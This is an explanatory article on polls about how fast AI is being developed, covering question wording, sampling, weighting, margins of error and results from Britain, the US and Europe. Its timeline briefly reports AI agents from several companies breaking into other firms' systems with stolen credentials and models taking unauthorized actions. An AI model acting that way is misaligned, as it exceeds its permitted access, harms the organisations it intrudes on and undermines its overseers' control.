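# Public opinion on the pace of AI development, in Britain and elsewhere

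## What the polls ask about and how a poll works

Since 2023, pollsters have asked people in Britain, the United States and elsewhere what they think about how fast companies are building more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and whether governments should slow that work, pause it or ban some of it. Campaigners and politicians quote the results, often as a single percentage. The meaning of that percentage depends on what the pollster asked, who answered and when.

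### AI development and the words around it

AI has no agreed definition. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, uses the term broadly, for computers doing complex tasks that people usually think require human reasoning. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learn from text and generate natural-sounding replies to whatever a user types.

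People's answers about AI use are weak evidence of their views on AI development. AI use is what people and organisations do with existing systems. Sippy and colleagues asked about eight uses, including spotting cancer risk on a scan, facial recognition in policing, driverless cars and deciding who is eligible for welfare. AI development means designing, training and testing new systems. Someone may be glad that AI can spot cancer risk and still want laboratories to stop training bigger models. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the research, covers views on development and regulation as one theme and attitudes to particular applications as another.

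Most of the argument about pace concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In December 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra, made by the American company OpenAI, the latest frontier model. Because more capable models keep replacing older ones, a poll question about "the most powerful AI systems" referred to much weaker systems in 2023 than the same question does now.

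Some polls ask about systems that nobody has built. Superhuman AI, or smarter-than-human AI, means AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Pollsters often use the two terms interchangeably, and they do not test whether respondents understand "superintelligence" in this sense.

Slowing AI development means continuing it at a lower speed. A pause is a temporary halt to building more powerful AI, usually until developers meet some safety condition. A ban is a legal prohibition on developing a stated kind of AI, with no end date unless the question gives one. People in the policy debate disagree over which of these they support. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down but in the same essay described stopping or pausing as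 "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an international agreement. Both men could truthfully answer yes to a poll question asking whether AI is moving too fast.

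### Four things a poll may measure

In a rating of the current pace, respondents say whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. *UK Compass*, which the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights produced from a December 2025 survey, includes such a question. Few respondents can have seen any measurement of the pace, so they are rating an impression. One measurement comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Pace ratings are unlikely to track a figure like that closely.

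A respondent's preferred pace is what they think should happen next: carry on, speed up, slow down, pause or stop. It does not always follow from their rating of the current pace. Someone may think AI is developing too fast but still want development to continue, because a pause at home might let another country take the lead.

Questions about support for a specific rule are narrower still. The pollster describes a measure, such as a licence for large models or a ban on superintelligence, and asks whether the respondent supports it. People can support a rule for reasons unrelated to pace. Someone who wants stronger laws because of deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) may have no view on how fast OpenAI trains its next model.

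Pollsters usually measure worry about AI by asking whether people are more concerned or more excited about it. Worry is a feeling, and Dreksler and colleagues point out that how people feel about something differs from what they think about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. They drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies and found that the vast majority of opinion questions are about what people think. There is less evidence on how people feel, and a high level of worry does not show which policy worried people would choose.

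The British figures on support for AI laws do not form a single trend, because they come from different kinds of question. *UK Compass* places its own finding on stronger AI laws at the end of a series of earlier figures and concludes that the rise is "not an artefact of how you ask the question". But for one of those earlier figures, which Sippy and colleagues also report, respondents saw a list of eight measures and ticked as many as they liked. 72% included laws and regulations among the things that would make them more comfortable with AI technologies. *UK Compass* set stronger laws against voluntary industry guidelines. Each figure is informative on its own, and the rise between two rounds of the same list is a fair comparison.

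### How pollsters draw and weight a sample

Pollsters question a sample of the country's adults and then adjust the sample. Most British polls on AI find respondents in one of two ways, illustrated here by YouGov and the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen).

YouGov runs an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, any adult can join, and the company recruits through advertising and partner websites. The Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker Technical Report* puts the active British membership at over 400,000 and lists search engine optimisation and refer-a-friend schemes among YouGov's recruitment methods. For each survey, YouGov selects panellists who together resemble the adult population in age, gender, education and other respects, and only they can open the questionnaire. Respondents earn points they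 can eventually exchange for small sums of money. A general-population survey typically has 1,000 to 2,000 respondents and takes one to five days.

The people who answer never match the population exactly, so YouGov weights the results by age, gender, social class, region and education. If graduates made up 40% of those who answered but only 30% of adults, each graduate would count as 0.75 of a person (30 divided by 40) and each non-graduate as about 1.17 (70 divided by 60). If 60% of the graduates and 70% of the non-graduates said AI was developing too fast, the raw result would be 66% and the weighted result 67%.

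NatCen runs a random-probability panel, in which each person in the population had a known chance of being invited. It recruits members through the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects addresses at random and invites participants to join the Opinion Panel at the end of the interview (NatCen, *Society Watch Technical Information*, 2025). Interviewers visited homes until 2019. Since 2020 the survey has mainly invited up to two adults in each household to answer online, with a telephone option. NatCen also recruits panel members from similar surveys in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

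For a wave in July 2025, NatCen drew 3,636 people at random from the panel, giving a higher chance of selection to groups the panel under-represents. It invited them online and sent reminders by post, email and text. After about two weeks, interviewers began telephoning those who had not replied, with up to eight calls and a larger voucher for the groups hardest to reach. After a month, 2,083 people had taken part, 144 of them by phone, a response rate of 57%. Each person's final weight is the product of three weights. The first corrects for who answered the original survey, the second for who joined the panel, stayed in it and was drawn for the wave, and the third for who answered this wave. The weighting variables include household income, housing tenure and interest in politics as well as the usual demographics.

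NatCen argues that probability sampling is worth the extra effort because people who vote less and engage less with society rarely volunteer for surveys, and about 10% of the public are not online. YouGov replies that every method has biases, that telephone polls typically reach fewer than 10% of the people they try to contact, and that the views of people with internet access now differ little from those of people without. Both organisations sell surveys, but an independent academic review from 2020 by Cornesse and others, which NatCen quotes, found probability samples generally more accurate than non-probability ones.

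Random recruitment also loses people. The 57% response rate doesn't count anyone who ignored the original survey, declined to join the panel or later dropped out. NatCen expected a return rate of only 19% when it planned extra British Social Attitudes interviews in Wales and Northern Ireland for 2025 (NatCen 2026). If that rate held for recruitment generally, and every participant joined the panel and stayed, a 57% response would leave about 11% of those first approached. The rate was probably higher for earlier recruits, whom interviewers met at home. NatCen still has the advantage of knowing whom it approached, so it can model who is missing.

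The most detailed British survey of AI on this panel is of limited help in measuring opinion on pace. In October and November 2024, NatCen invited 5,650 panellists to complete a questionnaire for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, and 3,513 (62%) did so. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes questions on uses of AI and how to govern them, but reports none on how fast companies should build more capable systems.

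The poll for the two institutes was also commissioned. An outside body pays for a commissioned poll and usually has a say in what to ask and what to publish. Many YouGov polls are commissioned too, and YouGov lets clients decide whether and how to publish their results. NatCen advertises its panel to customers who are "lobbying for a cause", among others, and the questions in a commissioned poll may not be neutral even if the sample is good.

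### The margin of error

A sample will differ from the population by luck alone. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If a pollster drew many samples in the same way and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure.

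If half of 2,344 respondents give a particular answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,344) ≈ 0.0202, or about ±2 points, so the true figure would plausibly lie between 48% and 52%. The margin is widest at 50% and shrinks towards the extremes, to about ±1.2 points for an answer that 10% give. With only 250 respondents, the margin at 50% is about ±6 points. The margin is also wider for a change between two separate polls. With 2,344 respondents in each and results near 50%, it is about ±2.9 points, so a rise from 50% to 52% may be due to sampling alone.

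Weighting widens the margin, because a poll in which some people count for more than others carries less information than an equally weighted poll of the same size. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight, measures this loss. If half of the 2,344 had a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, the effective sample would be 1,875 and the margin about ±2.3 points. The effect can be larger. *UK Compass* had 2,911 respondents, which would give a margin of ±1.8 points without weighting, but it states a margin of ±2.7 after weighting, equivalent to an unweighted sample of roughly 1,300 people. (It also states an effective base of 2,774, which is hard to reconcile with that margin.) The survey deliberately included extra ethnic minority respondents and voters in marginal seats, and weighting them back to their true share reduces precision.

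The formula also assumes random selection, but people choose to join an opt-in panel. The margin is then meaningful only if, after weighting, those who joined hold the same views as similar people who did not. Weighting by age and education cannot correct for differences between people who joined and people who did not within each age and education group. Such a difference is plausible for AI, because people who take online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others, and *UK Compass* found that those who have used AI are much more likely to be excited about it. If a panel has too many such people, it will understate concern, and a larger sample will have the same error with a smaller margin. The margin cannot show how big the error is on questions of pace. An error of a few points would not overturn a large majority but could reverse a close result.

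The margin of error also does not cover the wording of the question, which can change answers by more than sampling error does. One reason is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

### Events around the polls

A poll records opinion at one moment, so its timing also matters. The *UK Compass* survey, for instance, predates all the 2026 security breaches mentioned below.

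- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Over the following months other companies bring out large language models of their own, and members of the public begin using such systems directly.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, publishes the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It calls on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
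- November 2023: The British government hosts an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the announcement to 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose breaches by their own models between then and mid-September.
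- July 2026: Employees of the leading AI companies publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief counts over 1,100 signatories, Amodei among them. By 1 September both OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some work, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither is stopping.
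- September 2026: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", which calls on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, as EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports. On 28 September OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.
- 30 November 2026: In a second part to the essay, Amodei says that Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Within hours Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, propose flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

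## Ratings of the current pace

When pollsters ask people to rate the speed of AI development, most say it is too fast. In six surveys in Britain and the United States between November 2025 and September 2026, between about 60% and 71% of respondents gave that answer. Comparing these figures requires some care because the pollsters did not all ask about the same thing or offer the same answer options.

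### The British survey

In *The UK AI Compass*, the full report of the survey behind *UK Compass*, Stone (2026) found that 65% of British respondents thought AI was advancing too fast. Another 19% chose "about right", 2% "too slow" and 14% "not sure". The survey asked whether "the current pace of AI advances is happening too fast, too slow, about right". Because this question gave respondents no statement to agree with, the majority cannot be explained by people's tendency to agree with survey statements. The margin of error on the 65% is about ±2.6 points, which is small compared with the 46-point lead over "about right".

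Stone runs Diffusion.Au, which designed the survey with CPS Insights. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults through an online panel between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The sample included oversamples of 250 Black adults, 250 Asian adults and 400 voters in marginal seats (those won by less than three percentage points in 2024). Oversampling gives a pollster enough people in a small group to report on it separately. The report's summary calls the Asian group "South-East Asian", but its methodology section uses only "Asian".

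Diffusion then weighted the answers by gender, age, region, ethnicity and education. It used raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the sample matches the population on all of them. Anyone who preferred not to state their ethnicity or education got a weight of zero, which removed 137 people and left 2,774. The report's "effective base" is only this count of people, which is why it does not fit the stated margin of error.

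According to Stone, philanthropy paid for the work and no funder influenced what it examined or found. The report is still not neutral, since much of it advises politicians, campaigners and funders on how to build support for regulating AI. The pace question is fair, but Stone reads a lot into the answers when he writes that the public "feels overtaken by a technology it did not ask for". Respondents rated the pace of development and weren't asked whether they felt overtaken or had wanted the technology.

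### The American surveys

In the most recent American survey, which asked about AI technology "in the U.S.", 64% of adults thought it was developing too fast. The survey was run by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press news agency and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It questioned 2,140 adults from a random-probability panel, online or by telephone, between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

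YouGov polled adult citizens about the pace of AI development twice in spring 2026 for *The Economist*. The first poll surveyed 1,549 people on 9–11 May (YouGov, 2026), and 71% answered "too fast", according to *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). Three weeks later, 65% of 1,604 people gave that answer to a similar question, according to *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026).

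Two earlier American surveys gave slightly lower figures. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, surveyed US adults on 17–23 February 2026, and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). A Fox News poll of registered voters asked about the use of AI, not its development, and six in ten thought it was moving too quickly (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) described that poll as new in early February.

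| Poll | Fieldwork | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, UK | Nov–Dec 2025 | AI advances | 65% | 19% | 2% | 14% |
| Fox News, US | by early Feb 2026 | Use of AI in the US | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | not stated |
| Pew Research Center, US | Feb 2026 | AI advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, US | 9–11 May 2026 | AI development | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
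| YouGov, US | 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI advancing | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| Labow (AP-NORC), US | Sept 2026 | AI development in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

### Why similar figures can hide different results

The most likely explanation for the fall from 71% to 65% between the two YouGov polls is that only the second offered "not sure" as an answer. The three ratings add up to 100% in the first poll, while about 12% of respondents in the second gave none of them. The fall is larger than chance would usually produce (the margin on the change is about ±3.2 points for two simple random samples of this size, and weighting widens it somewhat), but it probably does not mean that Americans became calmer about AI in three weeks.

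If opinion did not change in those three weeks, the two polls also roughly show how unsure people answer when they have to choose. Without the extra option, "too fast" was six points higher, "about right" five points higher and "too slow" one point higher, so the unsure split about evenly between "too fast" and the other two answers. On that assumption, removing "not sure" from the British question would raise "too fast" from 65% to about 72%, and Pew's 63% would become 71%, both very close to the first YouGov poll. This is only an estimate from two samples, but it suggests that British and American adults rate the pace of AI similarly.

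It also makes AP-NORC's 64% look low. Almost everyone in that poll chose one of the three ratings, so its figure should be compared with the 71% of early May rather than the 65% from a British survey in which one in seven adults was unsure. Most of the difference comes from Republicans. In early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. For September, Labow reports 76% and 54%. Republicans made up 31% of YouGov's sample, so a 14-point fall among them would lower the national figure by about four points.

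One possible reason is that President Trump had opposed slowing AI down, arguing that it would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Another is that the phrase "in the U.S." may lead some people to think about falling behind other countries. The only two polls that named the United States in the question, AP-NORC's and Fox News's, had the most people answering "too slow" (8% and 6%, against 1% or 2% in the other polls). Nobody has tested either explanation. The two pollsters also recruit their panels differently, which could account for part of the gap.

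AP-NORC conducted its poll after the security breaches of summer 2026, but there is no sign of a jump in the share saying "too fast". The pollsters used different questions and panels, which could hide a small rise, but a large one would probably have shown up. Perhaps most people who would be alarmed by such news already thought AI was moving too fast.

### Who says "too fast"

The surveys disagree about whether younger or older people are more worried. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over gave the more worried answer in AP-NORC's poll. In YouGov's first May poll, 64% of under-30s and 79% of over-65s said "too fast". That 15-point gap is too large to be sampling error. The under-30s were about a fifth of the sample, roughly 310 people, and the margin of error on the gap is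 about ±10 points even after a generous allowance for weighting.

Other evidence supports YouGov's pattern. Fox News also found people aged 65 and over more likely than under-30s to say "too fast", and in YouGov's second poll 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. British results on worry, a separate question from pace, are similar. *UK Compass* reports that 63% of 18–24-year-olds and 78% of people aged 55 and over are concerned about the future of AI, although the figure is lower, at 58%, among those aged 35 to 44. Young Americans may have become more worried over the summer of 2026, but confirming this would require another poll with AP-NORC's wording. For now, the September poll is not good evidence that the young are generally more worried about pace than the old.

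Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" in every American poll that reports the split, but the gap ranged from 22 points in AP-NORC's poll to nine in YouGov's first and five in its second. More than half of Republicans gave that answer in each poll.

### "Too fast" and "faster than expected"

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% of American adults said AI development was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. The question compares the pace with respondents' expectations and doesn't ask them to rate the pace itself. Live interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults on randomly generated landline and mobile numbers between 19 and 23 March 2026, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. Before asking the question, they described AI as technology that lets computers do tasks people typically do, such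 as creating text and images and making decisions.

This question measures surprise. Someone who has long expected and dreaded very rapid progress would answer "about as fast" and still think AI was developing too fast, while an enthusiast might answer "faster" and be delighted. The results also show that the two questions are not interchangeable. If 71% of Americans think AI is moving too fast and only 51% find it faster than they expected, then at least 20% think it too fast without being surprised by it, though this figure is approximate because the two polls were taken two months apart. In Quinnipiac's poll, 54% of both Generation Z, the youngest adults, and baby boomers said "faster", whereas YouGov found that the share saying "too fast" rose steeply with age.

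At least one news report confused the two polls. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) credits both the 71% and the 51% to the *Economist*/YouGov poll, so a reader would conclude that the same people had answered both questions. It also reports that 63% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the university's own figure is 70%. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* credits each of the two pace figures to the right pollster.

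### What a rating can and cannot show

Ratings of pace show the public's general mood. In these surveys, few people in either country think AI is developing too slowly, however the question is worded. Ratings are also useful for comparing groups within one poll, because everyone answered the same question at the same time.

These ratings are much weaker evidence about AI development itself, because nobody knows what respondents take "AI development" to mean. Within a few weeks of each other, Fox News asked about the use of AI and Pew asked about AI advancing, and the results were about three points apart. The comparison is loose because one poll covered registered voters and the other all adults. Still, similar results are what one would expect if many people do not distinguish AI development from AI use.

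People the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll had quite ordinary concerns. In the Los Angeles Times version of the story, a truck driver in Minnesota talks about self-driving lorries taking his job and then about the film *Terminator*, and a teacher in Utah talks about the effects on children. Of the fourteen worries Stone asked about in Britain, fake photographs and videos were the most intense, with 51% extremely concerned. A policymaker can learn little about frontier models from ratings based on worries like these.

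Most people who say AI is advancing too fast do not expect a catastrophe. In YouGov's second poll, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. Since 65% of the same sample said AI was advancing too quickly, at least 43% must have said so without agreeing with that statement. In the first poll, 71% said "too fast" but only 51% were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, so at least 20% thought the pace too fast but were optimistic or unsure about that impact.

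News articles can also present a rating of the current pace as if it were a view on what should happen next. Pointer's article, which first appeared in *The Epoch Times*, describes AP-NORC's figures by age as the shares of people who think the technology "should be slowed". The figures almost certainly come from the question about whether AI is developing too fast, not from one about whether it should be slowed. AP-NORC asked separately what the government should prioritise, and about eight in ten put a high priority on keeping AI under human control, which people can want at any speed of development.

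## Choices between continuing, slowing, pausing and stopping

People who agree that AI is developing too fast can still disagree about what to do. Some pollsters ask what should happen next, and the options they offer have a large effect on the result. In September 2026, 48% of Americans in one poll wanted to pause AI development. In another, which began the day after the first ended, very few wanted to stop AI. The two results are compatible because pausing is different from stopping, and only the second poll let people choose to slow down.

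### Slower or faster

In August 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank. Vox reports that 72% wanted to slow down the development of AI and 8% wanted to speed it up, a gap far larger than the margin of error of about ±3 points. The institute was not neutral on the question. Its director, Daniel Colson, said in a statement on the results that society needs to "choose what risks we are willing to endure" for the sake of progress.

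In the same poll, 58% wanted the federal government to regulate AI thoroughly, so at least 14% must have wanted slower development without wanting thorough federal regulation. Respondents seem to agree more on slowing development than on who should enforce it.

A Fox News poll of registered voters had a similar result two years later. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten favoured a careful approach to developing AI, to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters disagreed on who should regulate it. The headline overstates support for slowing down, because someone who is happy with the current pace but wants thorough testing could easily have chosen the careful approach.

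Both questions group together everyone who wants some restraint. Someone who wants laboratories to spend an extra month on testing gives the same answer as someone who wants them closed. This produces large majorities, but a government could not tell from them which measure people would accept.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that the AI Policy Institute's results appeared to show a gap between elite and popular opinion. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and pollsters were asking the public about stronger measures.

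### Pause or continue

The largest of the September polls covered six countries: Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Public First, a London research firm, ran it for the news organisation POLITICO and questioned over 2,000 adults online in each country between 13 and 15 September 2026. Respondents could choose between pausing and continuing, or say they didn't know.

Each option included a reason. According to the Romanian news channel Digi24, the first was that AI is good enough now, so further development should pause to reduce the risks. The second was to continue development to gain "significant benefits". Anyone who thought AI was dangerous but not yet good enough could choose the pause only by accepting a reason they disagreed with.

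More people supported pausing AI development than continuing it in all six countries. The Ukrainian-language outlet Irtafax (2026) reports that 45.1% to 50.8% supported a pause, depending on the country, and 30.6% to 39.8% supported continuing. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. The pause therefore led by at least five points in every country, which is more than sampling error would usually produce.

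Digi24 also writes that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause, but this is wrong for at least three of the six countries. Support was 48% in the United States and France, and 45% in Germany. In Britain it was 50.8%, but the stated margin of error of ±2.2 points means the true figure could be just under half.

People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were the most evenly divided group in the published results. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which covers the 2,064 American respondents, 44% of them wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris, the figures were 58% and 28%. Overall, 22% of Americans didn't know, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters. So people who voted for neither, many of whom presumably didn't vote, must have been unsure much more often.

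The party differences were smaller in France. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (2026) reports that 48.3% of 2,094 French adults wanted a pause and 33.4% wanted to continue. Support for a pause was 55.8% among people planning to vote for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire, 50.6% among supporters of the centrist Ensemble and 48.4% among those of the far-right Rassemblement national.

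### The question about extinction

Public First also asked how likely advanced AI is to destroy humanity. Between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk.

| Answer | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 12.2% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 23.5% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 26.6% |
| At least moderate (sum of the above) | 63% | 62.3% |

The majority depends on the people who said "moderate". Without them, the share falls to 37% in the United States and about 36% in France. Respondents also chose words, not probabilities, so "moderate" could mean one in a hundred to one person and one in three to another. This helps to explain why only 22% of Americans had agreed in YouGov's second spring poll that superintelligence would kill everyone, since a person who sees a moderate risk of that outcome has no reason to agree that it would happen.

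*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes these answers as terror, which the question did not measure. In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk and 48.3% chose a pause, so at least 14% saw the risk but did not choose a pause. The equivalent figure for the United States is 15%. Some of these people may have wanted slower development or stricter rules, which Public First's question did not offer. American voters were also slightly more divided along political lines over the pause than over the risk. Landymore reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of ten points, compared with 14 points on the pause.

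### When stopping is one of the options

In an Opinium poll of British respondents, 37% said that development of the most powerful AI systems should pause until stronger safeguards are in place, and 18% said that development should stop altogether. The radio station LBC published the results in September 2026 in *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The article does not give the fieldwork dates, or the sample size needed to work out the margin of error. It also omits the answers of the other 45%, so it is unclear whether "slow down" was an option.

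In Opinium's poll, 55% of respondents wanted a pause or a stop, close to the 51% of British adults who chose a pause in POLITICO's poll, which did not offer a stop. The simplest reading is that about half of British adults want to halt development of the most powerful systems at least for a while, and that those who want to halt it for good choose a pause when that is the strongest option. If the two samples are alike, roughly a third of those who chose a pause in POLITICO's poll would have preferred a permanent stop. The 51% figure could therefore overstate support for a temporary pause and miss support for a permanent stop.

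Support for regulation was broader. Opinium found that 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, so at least 14% must have wanted more regulation but neither a pause nor a stop.

The American poll that offered slowing down as an option had a milder result. YouGov surveyed 2,051 American adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September and weighted the answers by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that "very few" thought AI should stop completely, and that people preferred to slow it down. CBS News attributes this to the benefits Americans expect, such as medical discoveries, and to their belief that the country needs AI to compete.

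The stated margin of error is ±2.5 points, compared with ±2.2 for POLITICO's samples of almost the same size. Probably only the ±2.5 figure accounts for weighting, so it is the more realistic margin for both polls.

CBS News's "very few" and Opinium's 18% refer to stopping different things, so they don't show that Americans are much less willing than the British to stop AI. CBS News writes of stopping AI altogether, which could include chatbots and medical software that people already use, while Opinium asked about developing the most powerful systems. Some Americans who would not give up AI might be quite willing to end the training of larger models. The CBS result is also weak evidence about support for a pause, since a person can reject a permanent stop and support a temporary one.

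### How the options divide opinion

| Poll | Country | Reported options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, Aug 2023 (Vox) | US | Slow down or speed up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, Dec 2025 (Balara) | US | Careful approach or rapid advancement | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Public First for POLITICO, Sept 2026 (The Blaze) | US | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
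| Public First for POLITICO, Sept 2026 (Digi24) | UK | Pause or continue | 51% pause |
| Opinium for LBC, Sept 2026 (LBC) | UK | Includes pause until safeguards are stronger, and stop | 37% pause, 18% stop |
| YouGov for CBS News, Sept 2026 (CBS News) | US | Includes slow down and stop | Preference for slowing, "very few" for stopping |

An invented example shows how the same public could give all these kinds of answer. Suppose that out of 100 people, 10 want to stop AI development, 24 want to pause it, 36 want to slow it down, 20 want to carry on as now and 10 don't know. If a pollster asks them to choose between slowing down and speeding up, 70 will choose to slow down. If the choice is between pausing and continuing, the 10 who want to stop will choose the pause. The 36 who want to slow down aren't offered that option, and if they split evenly, 52 people will choose to pause and 38 to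 continue.

If the pollster now offers all four options, support for a pause falls from 52 to 24 and support for continuing falls from 38 to 20. Nobody has changed their mind, but some people from both groups prefer "slow down" when it is offered. A campaigner for a pause could truthfully quote the 52, and an AI company could truthfully say that only one person in ten wants to stop.

Some evidence suggests that real respondents are spread out in this way. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 16 points more than had chosen a pause in POLITICO's poll two weeks earlier. If opinion did not change much in between, at least about one adult in six thought the pace too fast but did not choose a pause. Many of them would probably have chosen "slow down" if Public First had offered it. Amodei would also have had trouble answering POLITICO's question,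 since he wants the industry to slow down but opposes a pause.

Support for continuing AI development is not the same as support for its current speed. The Blaze describes the 31% of Americans who chose to continue as believing that development should continue "unabated", but the option did not include that word or anything like it. Some of the 31% may well have wanted development to continue more slowly.

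It is harder to say how many people switch to a middle option when a pollster offers one, because the September polls used different wordings and samples, and the Opinium and POLITICO polls covered Britain while the CBS poll did not. To measure the effect properly, a pollster would have to give the two lists of options to random halves of one sample.

Attaching a condition to a pause can also change who chooses it. A pause "until stronger safeguards are in place" has a purpose and an end, so people who look forward to better AI can support it as a delay, whereas an open-ended pause would mean giving up the benefits for an unknown time. Respondents may also assume different lengths of pause when they read the condition. One may think of a safety law that Parliament could pass within a year, and another of a technical solution that may never come.

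The highest support for a pause comes from an American survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe, over 15 points more than chose a pause in POLITICO's American sample. The safety condition may have raised support, but respondents also did not have to choose between rival options. Nearly three-quarters of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. If they had been allowed only one choice, support for the pause would have been lower.

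### The weeks before the September polls

All three September polls followed weeks of public warnings, many from inside the industry. After the joint letter and the security breaches of the summer, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest on 8 September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Public First began its fieldwork the next day, and while it was under way, on 14 September, Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax.

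Most people seem to have believed the warnings were sincere. When Public First asked whether AI company employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe it or are promoting their products, 49% of French respondents said the employees were sincere and 25% called it marketing, as did 26% in the United States. Priya Minhas of Opinium told LBC that the wider conversation was "cutting through" and changing behaviour as well as attitudes. Almost one in four British adults, and about a third of 18-to-34-year-olds, said that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. These are people's own accounts of what they did and why, and records of their AI use would be better evidence.

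The August 2023 poll shows that people already wanted AI to slow down before these warnings. It is less clear whether the warnings moved people from wanting a slower pace to wanting a pause. Support for a pause may have been unusually high in mid-September, and repeating POLITICO's question in a quieter month would help to settle this. Trump's intervention may have reduced support for a pause among his own voters.

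Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, thinks POLITICO's results fit the classic pattern of a technology panic. He points out that in every country except Spain at least a third of adults rarely or never use AI, and he expects their fear to fade as they gain experience. The British finding that people who have used AI are more excited about it gives his view some support.

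The French results by age do not fit his explanation. Only 4.8% of 18-to-24-year-olds in France never use AI, compared with 22% of all adults. Yet 55.3% of them wanted a pause, more than in any other age group. The sample probably included only about 200 people of that age, so their true support for a pause could be close to the national 48%. Even so, the French adults with the most experience of AI were no keener than the rest for its development to continue.

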